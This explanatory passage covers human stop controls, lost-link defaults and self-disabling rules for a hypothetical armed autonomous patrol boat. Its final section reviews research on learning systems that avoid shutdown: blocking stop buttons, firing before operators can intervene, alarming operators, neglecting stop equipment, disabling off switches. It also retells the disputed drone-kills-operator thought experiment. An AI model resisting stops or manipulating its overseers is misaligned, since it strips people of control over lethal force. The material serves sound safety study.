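Since some stops will come too late, it matters how much harm the weapon can do before it stops. Scharre calls this its damage potential. It depends on the weapon's power and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to correct it. If the patrol boat can attack a new target every 5 seconds and a stop takes 40 seconds to work, the boat could make eight attacks in that time, but only one if it has to wait for the operator after each attack.

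Identical weapons can also make the same mistake. Scharre thinks this is a major difference from human error, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. If one patrol boat fires on a fishing crew, the navy should stop every boat running the same software until it knows why the boat fired.

Scharre argues that people were still valuable as a fail-safe in 2003. They didn't prevent the two shoot-downs, but they halted the system before it could shoot down more aircraft. The argument is plausible, although people have to act on the first sign of trouble and sometimes don't.

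In December 2024 the U.S. cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One missile hit its target just after both crew members ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed. According to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. In that time the small craft in the patrol boat example could have covered 6 km.

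A crewed ship made this mistake, so it isn't evidence that autonomous weapons are worse. But the crew's information was poor in familiar ways. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, the identification system had been faulty for weeks, and people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists as causes too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough.

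### Ways to give the operator more time

Several remedies could help with the harder case, in which the alert comes at 600 m and the operator is 10 seconds short.

| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the encounter by withdrawing at 18 m/s | The craft needs 300 s to arrive, not 30 s | The boat leaves its station |
| Improve the display | If understanding takes 15 s, the operator is just in time | Design work and testing |
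| Give each operator fewer boats | Alerts are less likely to queue | More operators |
| Patrol a smaller area | Fewer alerts, though no more time for each | Less water covered |
| Default to no attack | A late answer no longer leads to a shot | The boat or a ship may be lost |

Withdrawing gives the operator by far the most time, if nobody is behind the boat. An earlier alert would also help, but if the boat reports every craft at 2,000 m, the operator may start to ignore the alerts.

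An operator who supervises several boats may stop some of them too late. If two boats send alerts at 1,200 m at the same moment, the operator spends 35 seconds on the first, and the second stop takes effect after 75 seconds, 15 seconds too late. If each boat raises six alerts an hour, one boat keeps its operator busy for about 6% of the time and ten boats for 58%, so with ten boats more than half of all alerts will arrive while the operator is dealing with another. A real attack on several boats would be worse because the alerts would come together.

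A display can also show too much. Scharre notes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced about 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a crucial valve was stuck open. The patrol boat's operator needs a camera picture, the craft's track, the positions of known friendly and civilian vessels, the time left before the boat may fire, and a clear warning if any sensor has failed. It may be wise to show the picture a few seconds before the software's label so that the operator forms an independent view.

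Someone other than the operator may have some of the most useful information. Newdick (2026) recounts in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* how U.S. fighter pilots shot down two U.S. helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The pilots twice reported that they couldn't identify the helicopters electronically. The crew of a radar aircraft knew that friendly helicopters were in the area but didn't tell the pilots. A coastguard that knows where the fishing boats are should therefore be able to send their positions straight to the operator's screen.

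A smaller search area limits what a faulty weapon can find. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target, while the Harpy drone can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in their targeting software, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across something it shouldn't attack. A commander could permit the patrol boat to fire only in a marked zone around the ship it protects.

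Defaulting to no attack protects the fishing crew best, because an operator who is slow, distracted or confused then does them no harm. But it doesn't solve automation bias. The operators who shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot, and they did. The default is therefore useful mainly when operators also have better information and enough time to look at it.

### When delay loses the engagement

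The military objection is that a weapon that waits for a person may be destroyed, along with whatever it protects. Hawley criticizes Patriot but takes this objection seriously. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people who must approve each shot could be overwhelmed, and so could people who distrust the system and interfere too often. He thinks the Air Force's restrictions in 2003 effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask for permission to engage a ballistic missile. Automation also had successes in that war. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

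The objection is right for incoming missiles. A person can still decide when to switch on the automatic mode, in which direction and for how long, and the software can block shots near known friendly aircraft. The U.S. system that defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds blocks such shots and has an operator confirm each target.

The objection is much weaker for a single craft at 20 m/s. If nobody is behind the boat, waiting risks only the boat. Even if a crewed ship is 1,000 m behind it, the ship's crew has another 50 seconds to defend themselves before the craft arrives. Delay can also improve a decision. In the Tornado case, a few more moments would probably have changed the classification.

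But with ten fast craft, the operator would need almost six minutes to judge them one by one, at 35 seconds each. The operator could instead decide once whether the ship is under attack and, if so, let the boat engage craft that meet strict conditions within a small zone, while keeping a single stop control for all of them. Some of those craft might still have innocent crew, so a commander should accept this arrangement only when there are people to protect and no better defence is available.

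### When the operator should press stop

An operator with 40 seconds shouldn't have to invent a standard for using the button. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive provided for human intervention but gave no specific guidelines on when to use it, and they argue that such guidelines are needed. They don't supply a list. For the patrol boat in peacetime, a reasonable one would be to press stop if:

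- anything the operator sees or hears conflicts with the boat's classification of the craft;
- the operator still can't tell what the craft is 10 seconds before the boat may fire, allowing for the link delay;
- a camera, radar or identification system fails during the encounter;
- anyone reports that the boat is firing on friendly forces or civilians, even if the report is unconfirmed.

None of these requires the operator to prove that the boat is wrong. The fourth would have called for an immediate stop on the Gettysburg. The second deliberately favours the people in the craft. It would be too cautious in a war at sea, where a commander might reasonably drop it when a crewed ship is in danger.

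The navy also shouldn't punish an operator for a stop that followed these rules but turns out to be mistaken. If operators expect to lose their jobs over a lost boat, they will hesitate when they have very few seconds to act.

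## What the weapon does when contact is lost

An operator can't stop a weapon remotely if the radio link has failed. Suppose the patrol boat loses its link when the small craft is 1,000 m away and 50 seconds from arriving. The cause could be a jammer, a broken aerial or bad weather, and nobody will find out which in time. The boat will follow its lost-link default, which is the behaviour its designers and commander chose beforehand.

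The default has to specify both where the boat goes and whether it may still fire. These are separate choices, because a boat can keep patrolling with its gun locked or head home with the gun ready.

### Five default actions

| Default | What it protects | Whom it endangers | What a jammer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The mission | Anyone the software misidentifies | A boat that nobody can stop |
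| Hold fire and wait | People near the boat | Anyone the boat is guarding | A boat that can't shoot |
| Return to base | The boat and its secrets | Vessels along the route | An unguarded station |
| Deactivate | People the boat might have shot | Vessels that may hit the drifting hull | A boat to tow away |
| Self-destruct | The boat's secrets | Anyone near the explosion | A destroyed boat |

If the boat keeps attacking after it loses contact, an enemy can't defeat it just by jamming its radio. But an enemy who wanted an incident could jam the link while a fishing fleet was passing and hope for a mistake that the operator couldn't prevent. Continuing to attack crewed vessels is therefore defensible only in war, for a short time, and where the commander has good reason to think there are no civilians in the area. The boat can keep shooting down incoming missiles without a link.

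Holding fire is the best default in peacetime. Its main drawback is the risk to a crewed ship behind the boat, because jamming can stop the boat from firing just before an attack. An officer on that ship could take over through a short-range link, which at 1,000 m is usually harder to jam than a link to a distant base. The ship also has its own weapons.

If nobody is behind it, the boat can hold fire and still try to save itself. Withdrawing at full speed extends the remaining time from 50 seconds to 500, and the link may recover in that time.

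A weapon that loses contact can return to base only if its engine and navigation work and its route is clear. The damage that breaks the link can also prevent the return. In June 2015, a fuel leak caught fire on a Predator, a remotely piloted U.S. drone. According to the U.S. Air Force, the fire damaged the data link, electrical system and flight controls, so the aircraft couldn't fly its preset "emergency lost link profile" and crashed. Another Predator lost contact in May 2009 and never returned. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) put the loss at about $3.9 million, and searchers had found no crash site. In a similar case in September 2017, U.S. Air Force investigators couldn't determine why the link hadn't recovered.

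Deactivation leaves an unpowered boat in the water, perhaps in a shipping lane at night. Automatic self-destruction is worse, because links often fail for innocent reasons. Suppose each of a navy's 20 boats loses contact for more than a minute about once a week. If the boats destroyed themselves after a minute of silence, the navy would lose most of them within a couple of weeks even without an enemy.

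How long contact has been lost therefore matters as much as what the boat does in response. At one attack every 5 seconds, the boat could make 12 in an unsupervised minute, so it should hold fire within a few seconds of losing contact. Holding fire does little harm if the link comes straight back. The boat can wait several minutes before leaving its station, and it should wait hours before doing anything irreversible.

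### The Reaper that stopped responding

In September 2009 the U.S. Air Force shot down one of its own drones, an MQ-9 Reaper, after its operators lost control of it during a combat mission. According to the official account, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. It hit a mountainside, and no civilian injuries were reported.

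Leaked Pentagon documents revealed more details the next year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the armed drone was heading for Tajikistan, and its controllers had tried repeatedly to regain contact. An F-15E fighter hit the drone's engine with a missile. A controller then regained control at the last minute and steered the Reaper into the mountain. An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian magazine, for *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order to engage came only after the controllers had tried every other option.

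The Reaper incident is good evidence about lost links, although the aircraft was remotely piloted and the incident did not involve an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. After losing contact, the combat drone in effect continued, and it nearly entered another country. The link came back after everyone had given up on it, which let a person choose where the aircraft fell. A drone set to blow itself up when contact failed would have come down wherever it was at the time.

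A navy can't rely on doing the same with its boats, because it needs an aircraft or a ship close enough to catch them. Commanders who send a boat beyond that range should give it stricter limits.

### Instructions fixed before the mission

If nobody can give orders during the mission, people have to make the decisions earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes recording them in an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact, or while events move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow.

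Devitt takes the idea from medicine. In the 1970s, patients began using advance care directives to refuse treatment, such as tube feeding, if they later became unable to decide for themselves. A control directive likewise lets someone decide in advance, without time pressure and with expert advice.

The planning matters at least as much as the document. A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts rehearses the mission in simulation, slowing down or speeding up events so that people can think about them. For the patrol boat, the team could stretch the last 50 seconds of an encounter to ten minutes, then compress six uneventful hours into a few minutes. They would use what they learned to set the boat's decision rules. At sea, the boat compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, takes the authorised actions and keeps a record, which it sends when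 communications return.

Devitt lists nine kinds of content, which nations would adapt:

- a description of the system and its weaknesses
- the conditions it can operate in
- the missions and limits the commander has authorised
- the legal obligations
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which behaviour
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged platform and how to retrieve it
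- the records to keep for a later review.

The item on damaged platforms is easy to overlook, but it covers the patrol boat drifting with a dead engine.

The medical precedent is also a warning. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. A dying patient's condition changes quickly, and no conversation beforehand can cover every combination of illness and treatment. War is also hard to predict. Devitt replies that an autonomous system is simpler than a patient, because designers can restrict it to a few functions that people can plan for, and there is no risk, as there is with a patient, of a change of mind about the agreement.

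This reply is fair for a boat that only has to hold fire and go home, but much weaker for one that has to pick targets. The medical and military cases differ in two other ways. A patient mainly accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander who signs a control directive accepts risks to a fishing crew who haven't agreed to them. And a doctor can notice when a care directive doesn't fit the situation, while the boat's software may not.

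The comparison does help in judging responsibility. A patient's consent means little if the doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt argues that a commander with only partial information similarly can't be fully responsible for the result. If the manufacturer knew that the boat's camera confuses nets with weapons in heavy rain and didn't tell the commander, the commander's signature shouldn't shift the blame away from the manufacturer.

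A directive also needs an expiry time, because a boat out of contact can't be told that its orders are out of date. Musandu (2014) proposes a rule that stops an autonomous weapon's attacks when its clock reaches the start of a ceasefire. That works only if someone scheduled the ceasefire and loaded its start time before contact failed. It's safer for all authority to attack to expire after a fixed period. In any situation the directive doesn't cover, the boat should hold fire.

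### The stop channel as a weakness

Any channel that lets the operator stop the boat gives an enemy something to attack. The enemy can jam it so that real orders don't arrive, send forged orders, or steal the codes that make an order look genuine.

#### Destroying nuclear missiles after launch

The physicist Sherman Frankel examined this problem for nuclear missiles in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if one of them launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, it would make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel found that the U.S. government had never deployed a way to do this for nuclear-armed missiles, although safety officers could destroy test missiles in flight.

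Frankel proposed a coded radio signal, relayed by satellite, that would destroy a missile in flight. The obvious objection was that an enemy might get the code and destroy missiles that a president had meant to launch. Frankel answered the objection in stages.

The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about one in 43 million.

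To guard against interception, the missile's owner would change the code regularly and encrypt each new code with a random key stored by both the owner and the missile. An enemy who learned one key would learn nothing about the next.

To guard against theft, the owner would store codes in separate places, so that a spy could compromise only a few missiles. The owner could also split each code into pieces and require several centres to combine theirs.

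Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send a "disable code" that permanently switched off the missile's destruct mechanism, so that a stolen destruct code would no longer work.

Frankel found no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject the system on grounds of national security. He seems right about guessing and interception, but theft depends on people, and he accepted that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. Retired submarine commanders disliked the idea, mainly because it would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. Another objection was that a president who could call missiles back might be tempted to launch them as a bluff. Frankel thought this unrealistic given the previous 40 years.

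#### What carries over to the boat

A forged command would do less harm to the patrol boat's side, because it would stop at most one engagement, whereas a stolen set of destruct codes might cripple a nuclear deterrent. But an enemy would have longer to guess the boat's code, since the boat may be at sea for months and a missile flies for only about half an hour. If the boat accepted 100 attempts an hour for 90 days, an enemy could make 216,000 guesses, and the chance of finding a 32-bit code would rise to about one in 20,000. Doubling the code's length to 64 bits would make that chance negligible again.

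Frankel's disable code doesn't suit a stop order because it only makes sense if the decision to attack is final. The patrol boat's operator may see children on deck at any moment, so nobody should be able to switch off the stop order.

Jamming was a smaller worry for Frankel's system, since the country in the missile's path would want the destruct signal to get through. For the boat, designers can largely solve the problem by having the operator's station send a short permission every second and letting the boat fire at crewed vessels only while these keep arriving. A jammer who blocks the stop order then blocks the permissions too, and the boat holds fire against crewed vessels. Each permission must be new, or an enemy could record old ones and play them back. The permissions also prove only that the link works, and the operator may not be watching.

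With this arrangement, an enemy gains little by forging a stop, because jamming already has the same effect. Other orders need more care:

| Order | What a forger gains | How the boat should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The boat holds fire | Obey at once, then check |
| Cancel a stop | The boat may fire again | Check first |
| Deactivate | A drifting boat, easy to seize | Hold fire, then check before shutting down |
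| Self-destruct | An explosion, perhaps beside people | Check first, and require two people |

Each boat should also have its own codes, so that an enemy who takes one boat apart can't give orders to the rest.

Commanders may still come to trust the stop command too much. An officer might give the boat loose limits, assuming that somebody can always call it off, when nobody can do so during the first minute of jamming.

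### Mines and torpedoes that disable themselves

States agreed more than a century ago that some weapons must become harmless when nobody controls them. Mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had threatened merchant shipping, and Hague Convention VIII followed in 1907. The text, as the U.S. State Department reproduces it, forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them
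- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The first of these is close to a lost-link rule, with a time limit. But its legal force was always weak. The convention applies only if every country in the war is a party to it. Haines (2014) points out in *1907 Hague Convention VIII* that it has never strictly applied in any war, and that it covers only mines that explode on contact. He still concludes that it has influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

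#### The figures for 1,000 mines

The 1996 mines protocol to the CCW sets numerical standards for land mines. It has been in force since 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

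| Time after laying 1,000 mines | What the protocol allows |
|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 100 have failed to self-destruct |
| 120 days | At most 1 still works as a mine |

If the first mechanism fails in 10% of the mines, the backup has to disable at least 99% of those so that no more than one mine in 1,000 stays active.

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty clock, a mine may neither self-destruct nor deactivate on time. A battery is a good backup because it disables the mine by running out, without any signal or moving part. The patrol boat's permission to fire likewise expires without a signal.

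The time limits for mines don't suit the patrol boat. Up to 100 of the mines may remain dangerous for months, but they stay roughly where they landed. A sea mine drifting in a current of 0.5 m/s covers 1.8 km in the hour that the Hague convention allows. At 18 m/s, the patrol boat covers almost 65 km in an hour and can look for targets on the way. Both an hour and 30 days are therefore far too long for it to stay armed without supervision.

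#### Whether the old law covers a boat

The 1996 protocol doesn't apply to anti-ship mines at sea, so it can't bind the patrol boat directly. The Hague rules might, depending on how the boat is classified. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) considers whether such a craft is a warship, a torpedo or a mine, and finds no settled answer. A craft meant to be used once looks like a torpedo, but the patrol boat should return after use, so it probably isn't one.

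*From technology to law*, a more recent legal article on sea drones, concludes that a craft with nobody aboard can't be a warship because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a crew. It also concludes that armed sea drones have more in common with naval mines. The U.S. Navy disagrees, and holds that a warship's crew may operate it remotely. The Newport Manual, a 2025 guide to the law of naval warfare, accepts autonomous warships but classes the expendable explosive boats in the Russia–Ukraine war as weapons.

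If the patrol boat is a warship, the Hague rules on mines and torpedoes don't apply to it. But Nasu and Letts note that the torpedo rule's purpose of protecting innocent vessels could justify extending it to recoverable craft. That seems sensible as policy, whatever the law turns out to be, because a recoverable boat is no less dangerous to a fishing crew.

A simple torpedo has missed when it passes its target and runs out of fuel, but a craft that steers itself can turn round and try again, so it is harder to tell when it has missed. A commander should settle this in the mission parameters by limiting each attack to a set time, area and number of passes. Once the craft reaches any of these limits, it counts as having missed and must become harmless.

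### Self-destruction to prevent capture

As long as the patrol boat can move, returning home both preserves it and keeps it from the enemy. If its engine fails, these aims conflict, because an intact boat is more useful to the enemy if they reach it first.

Preventing capture can also get the owner's own troops killed. *View bleaker than official portrayal of war in Afghanistan*, a New York Times report on leaked military documents carried by NDTV, describes U.S. troops making risky trips to reach crashed drones before the Taliban could take the drones' weapons. In September 2009, a mechanical failure brought down a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile about 70 miles from its intended airfield, and friendly ground forces destroyed what was left, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2010). The best argument for self-destruction is that it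 might spare troops such trips.

Under Musandu's rules, the weapon disarms if it can no longer move or if non-hostile people capture it, and it self-destructs if hostile people capture it. But another rule destroys the weapon whenever it can't move. Read literally, the rules would make a boat with a dead engine both disarm and self-destruct. Musandu's software treats such a clash as an anomaly, cancels both actions and waits for new information, so the boat would drift with its gun still armed. Designers could fix this by ranking the rules, with disarmament first.

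It is much harder to tell who has captured the boat. Near fishing grounds, the first people to reach it will probably be a fishing crew hoping to help or to get a reward. If the software misidentifies them as enemies, the boat explodes and kills them. Even when the people aboard are enemies, a boat that explodes after someone boards it works much like a booby-trap, which the 1996 protocol restricts on land. The explosive charge is also a constant danger to the boat's maintenance crew, and Musandu warns that tampering with a weapon's switch can set off an attack.

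Erasing the boat's data and codes and locking its gun hurts nobody, so the boat can do both automatically, even on weak evidence of capture. The next step, flooding the hull, is much safer than an explosion, but it could drown somebody below deck, and in shallow water an enemy's divers could recover the wreck. The boat should therefore sink itself only on an operator's order, after its cameras show that nobody is aboard or alongside. Setting off an explosive charge should require the same conditions and a second person's approval, and a boat on peacetime patrol is better off without explosives.

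A boat out of contact therefore can't destroy itself, and an enemy will sometimes capture the hull. A navy that can't accept this should keep its most secret equipment off the boat, or keep a crewed vessel near enough to recover or sink it.

For a peacetime patrol, the commander's directive might set out the following timetable. The times are illustrative.

| Time without contact | Nobody behind the boat | Crewed ship behind the boat |
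|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Hold fire and avoid the craft | Hold fire and stay in the craft's path |
| 30 seconds | Try a backup link | Offer control to an officer on the ship |
| 10 minutes | Head for a meeting point away from shipping | Stay with the ship |
| 6 hours, or sooner if capture looks likely | Erase secret data and lock the gun | The same, unless the ship has control |
| Any length of time | Never self-destruct without an order | Never self-destruct without an order |

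The first row's ban on firing doesn't cover incoming missiles and torpedoes. An enemy who knows the timetable can still make the vessel leave its station by jamming for ten minutes, so a commander who needs the position watched should have another vessel ready to take over.

When the link returns, the boat shouldn't automatically regain permission to fire. Vessels have moved during the outage, orders may have changed, and whoever jammed the link may have let it recover on purpose. The operator should see the boat's position, the recording of what happened during the outage and the vessels now around the boat before deciding whether to renew the permission.

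## Keeping a learning system from working against a stop order

If the boat's software learns from experience, it may itself undermine a stop order, just as jamming or a slow operator can. Training can reward behaviour that makes stops rarer or less effective, without the software having any fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the incentive to ordinary goal-seeking, since a machine can't achieve its objective once somebody has switched it off.

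### How a stop becomes an obstacle

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose the patrol boat's designers give it 10 points for a completed mission and nothing for a mission the operator stops. If the operator stops 30% of missions and all the others succeed, a boat that obeys averages 7 points, while one that ignored stops would average 10. Training therefore reinforces any way of avoiding stops that still averages more than 7 points.

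In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe how a learning robot could discover by accident how to avoid being stopped. The robot sometimes tries random actions, and one of them happens to block the way to its stop button. Nobody can interrupt that trial, so it runs longer and the robot collects more reward. The robot may then block the button from then on, even if it doesn't know what a button is.

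An armed boat that loses points when an operator stops its attack could learn to patrol behind a headland where the radio link is poor. It could also learn to fire sooner. If an operator needs 40 seconds to stop an attack, a boat that fires 30 seconds after its alert loses no points, and its engineers might conclude that it had simply become quicker.

Stops can also teach a system to avoid useful work. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside and 0.6 for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The outdoor job therefore earns the robot only about 0.5 points on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes carried in.

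The boat's destruction ends its future rewards, just as a permanent stop would. Suppose training counts reward over the boat's whole working life, with 20 successful missions still to come, worth 10 points each. Losing the boat then loses 200 points, even if nobody meant to give its survival any weight. If the penalty for wrongly killing a fishing crew is 100 points, then under the threshold formula used earlier, firing scores better once the probability of an attack exceeds 100/(100 + 200), or one in three. Counting each mission separately cuts the loss to at most 10 points and raises the threshold to 0.91.

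Software that only recognises things doesn't have this incentive. A camera system trained on labelled pictures is scored on whether its labels are correct, so a stop never changes its score. The risk comes from software that has learned from mission rewards where to patrol or when to propose an attack. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Corrigibility* (2015) that it is easy to program simple machines to shut down, and that the difficulty begins when a system can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. The patrol boat is much closer to a simple machine, but Riedl and Harrison's robot shows that a system can learn to get round a stop by trial and error, without any such reasoning.

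### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story about a weapon turning on its operator describes a simulation that was never run. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023, and it sounded as though the simulation had taken place. In his account, a drone had to destroy air defence missiles, and a human had the final say on each strike. When the human refused permission, the drone killed the human. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the human's orders.

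The Air Force said it had run no such simulation, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, although he still called it "a plausible outcome". Full Fact had no details of where the thought experiment came from when it published *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023). The story is therefore not evidence of how any real weapon behaves.

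The second half of the thought experiment, in which the drone is penalised for killing its operator and instead destroys the tower that relays the stop order, is better than the first. Soares and colleagues had already argued that penalties for particular kinds of bad behaviour leave the underlying incentive in place, so a capable system will search for something the penalties don't cover.

The first half of the story depends on a strange design in which the drone treats silence as permission to fire. If it needed a human's approval, it would gain nothing by killing that human. The patrol boat can fire at crewed vessels only while fresh permissions keep arriving, so it would gain nothing by destroying the tower. But it could still gain by influencing the person who gives permission, for example by learning to send alerts that make every craft look dangerous.

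### Making a stop cost nothing

One remedy is to compensate the system for being stopped. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI surrounded by explosives, with a person holding the detonator. If the AI scores the same whether or not the explosives go off, it has no reason to seize the detonator. On the patrol boat, a stopped mission would earn the same 10 points as a completed one, so the boat would average 10 either way.

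The reward for a stopped mission has to be set correctly. With a reward of 6, the boat averages 8.8 and can still gain up to 1.2 points by avoiding stops. With a reward of 12, it averages 10.6 and gains by provoking them. Soares and colleagues warn that an overcompensated system might deliberately do harm to get someone to press its shutdown button. The boat might, for instance, learn to steer at fishing boats because this alarms the operator into stopping it.

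The right amount also changes during a mission. In fog, when perhaps only 60% of unstopped missions succeed, a mission is worth 6 points, and a fixed payment of 10 is too generous. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version that keeps recalculating:

compensation = expected reward without a stop − expected reward with a stop

Even this version has two serious faults. The first is that the system has no reason to maintain its stop equipment. If the boat would lose a tenth of a point in patrol time by restarting a faulty stop receiver, it scores higher by leaving the receiver broken, because the compensation makes up for any points it would lose from a failed stop.

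The second problem is that the system can gain by "managing the news". Soares and colleagues use the example of a coin flip that gives the system a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the system only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own stop button whenever the coin lands tails, it keeps running only on heads, so the compensation for being stopped rises to 10 and the system gets 10 either way. A boat trained this way might learn to alarm its operator into stopping it whenever a mission was going badly.

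Cruder versions can fail before anyone has a chance to press the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the system receives only what it would expect on reaching the point where someone can press the button, it may gain by avoiding that point. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an improved method that gives a system reason to stay ready for a stop, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

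Compensation assumes that the system can estimate the value of its mission at every moment. That is hard in war, when a small boat may be fishing one moment and attacking the next. Compensation also makes the system as indifferent to a stop order forged by an enemy as to a real one, so a separate mechanism has to verify who sent the order.

### Leaving stops out of the learning

Orseau and Armstrong try to keep stops from affecting what the system learns. When the operator presses the stop button, the software temporarily replaces the system's choice of action with a safe one. The system should then learn to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

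Whether interruptions change what a system learns depends on its learning method. Suppose an autonomous boat is in a situation where finishing the mission would earn 10 points, but 30% of the time the operator forces it to hold fire, earning nothing. Q-learning, a standard method, values that situation by the best action available next, which gives 10. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, including forced ones, which gives an average of 7. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, interruptions don't change what Q-learning learns, and that a small change to Sarsa achieves the same.

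It is unclear whether every learning method can easily be changed so that the system doesn't learn to work against a stop order. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test problems, lists policy-gradient methods among those that aren't safely interruptible without changes. These methods are popular for training robots, so a navy should ask which method its supplier used.

The proof also requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if a stop always works. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the system can ignore a stop 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000. That would be unacceptable on an armed boat, so the system should learn in simulation, where ignoring a stop is harmless, and the boat that goes to sea should obey every stop.

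The approach also assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward. An operator who stops an attack on a fishing crew has found a mistake, but a system that learns nothing from stops will propose the same attack again. Engineers therefore need to use the recording to correct the camera software separately. If the training also treats jamming as an interruption, the boat won't learn to avoid waters where an enemy keeps jamming it, even though its commander would probably want it to.

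With several boats, stopping one can affect what the others learn. If two boats share a reward, for example, the second could learn to get in the way of the operator's radio signal to the first. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to groups.

Riedl and Harrison propose a more elaborate method, in which a stop button halts the physical machine but switches the learning software to a simulated world. The software keeps earning reward there, so it never learns to associate the button with losing it. The simulation has to be close enough to reality that the software gets the same results in both. This could work for a warehouse robot, which can stand still when stopped. But a stopped patrol boat still has to hold its position and avoid other vessels, so it would need separate navigation software connected to the real sensors.

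### Making the system unsure of its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which the system tries to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

Suppose an attack on the small craft is worth +20 if the craft is hostile and −10 if it is harmless, with equal chances, and holding fire is worth 0. Acting alone averages 5. If the boat waits for an operator who knows whether the craft is hostile, it gets 20 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 10. A stop then helps the boat by preventing a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting alone if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is better if the action could be either good or bad.

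Operators sometimes choose wrongly. If they do so at a rate *e*, regardless of the kind of craft, waiting yields 10 − 15*e*, which is better than 5 only while *e* is below one third. The more confident the software is, the less human error it takes to make waiting the worse choice.

| Software's estimate that the craft is hostile | Acting alone | Waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which acting alone scores higher |
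|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 95% | 18.5 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 19.7 | 19.8 | 0.5% |

The first column is only the software's estimate, and it may be badly wrong. An overconfident boat would therefore have the strongest incentive to ignore its operator when a stop matters most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer, citing a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. A tired operator with a grainy picture is far more competent than a toddler, but could easily have an error rate of 2.6%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and the machine's decision to defer still depends on both.

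*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system can gain by disabling its off switch even when its operator is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. For example, an autonomous boat's camera might pick up a rocket launcher for half a second, too briefly for it to appear on the operator's slow video link. Not having seen the launcher, the operator would sensibly stop the attack, so the boat would score higher by not asking.

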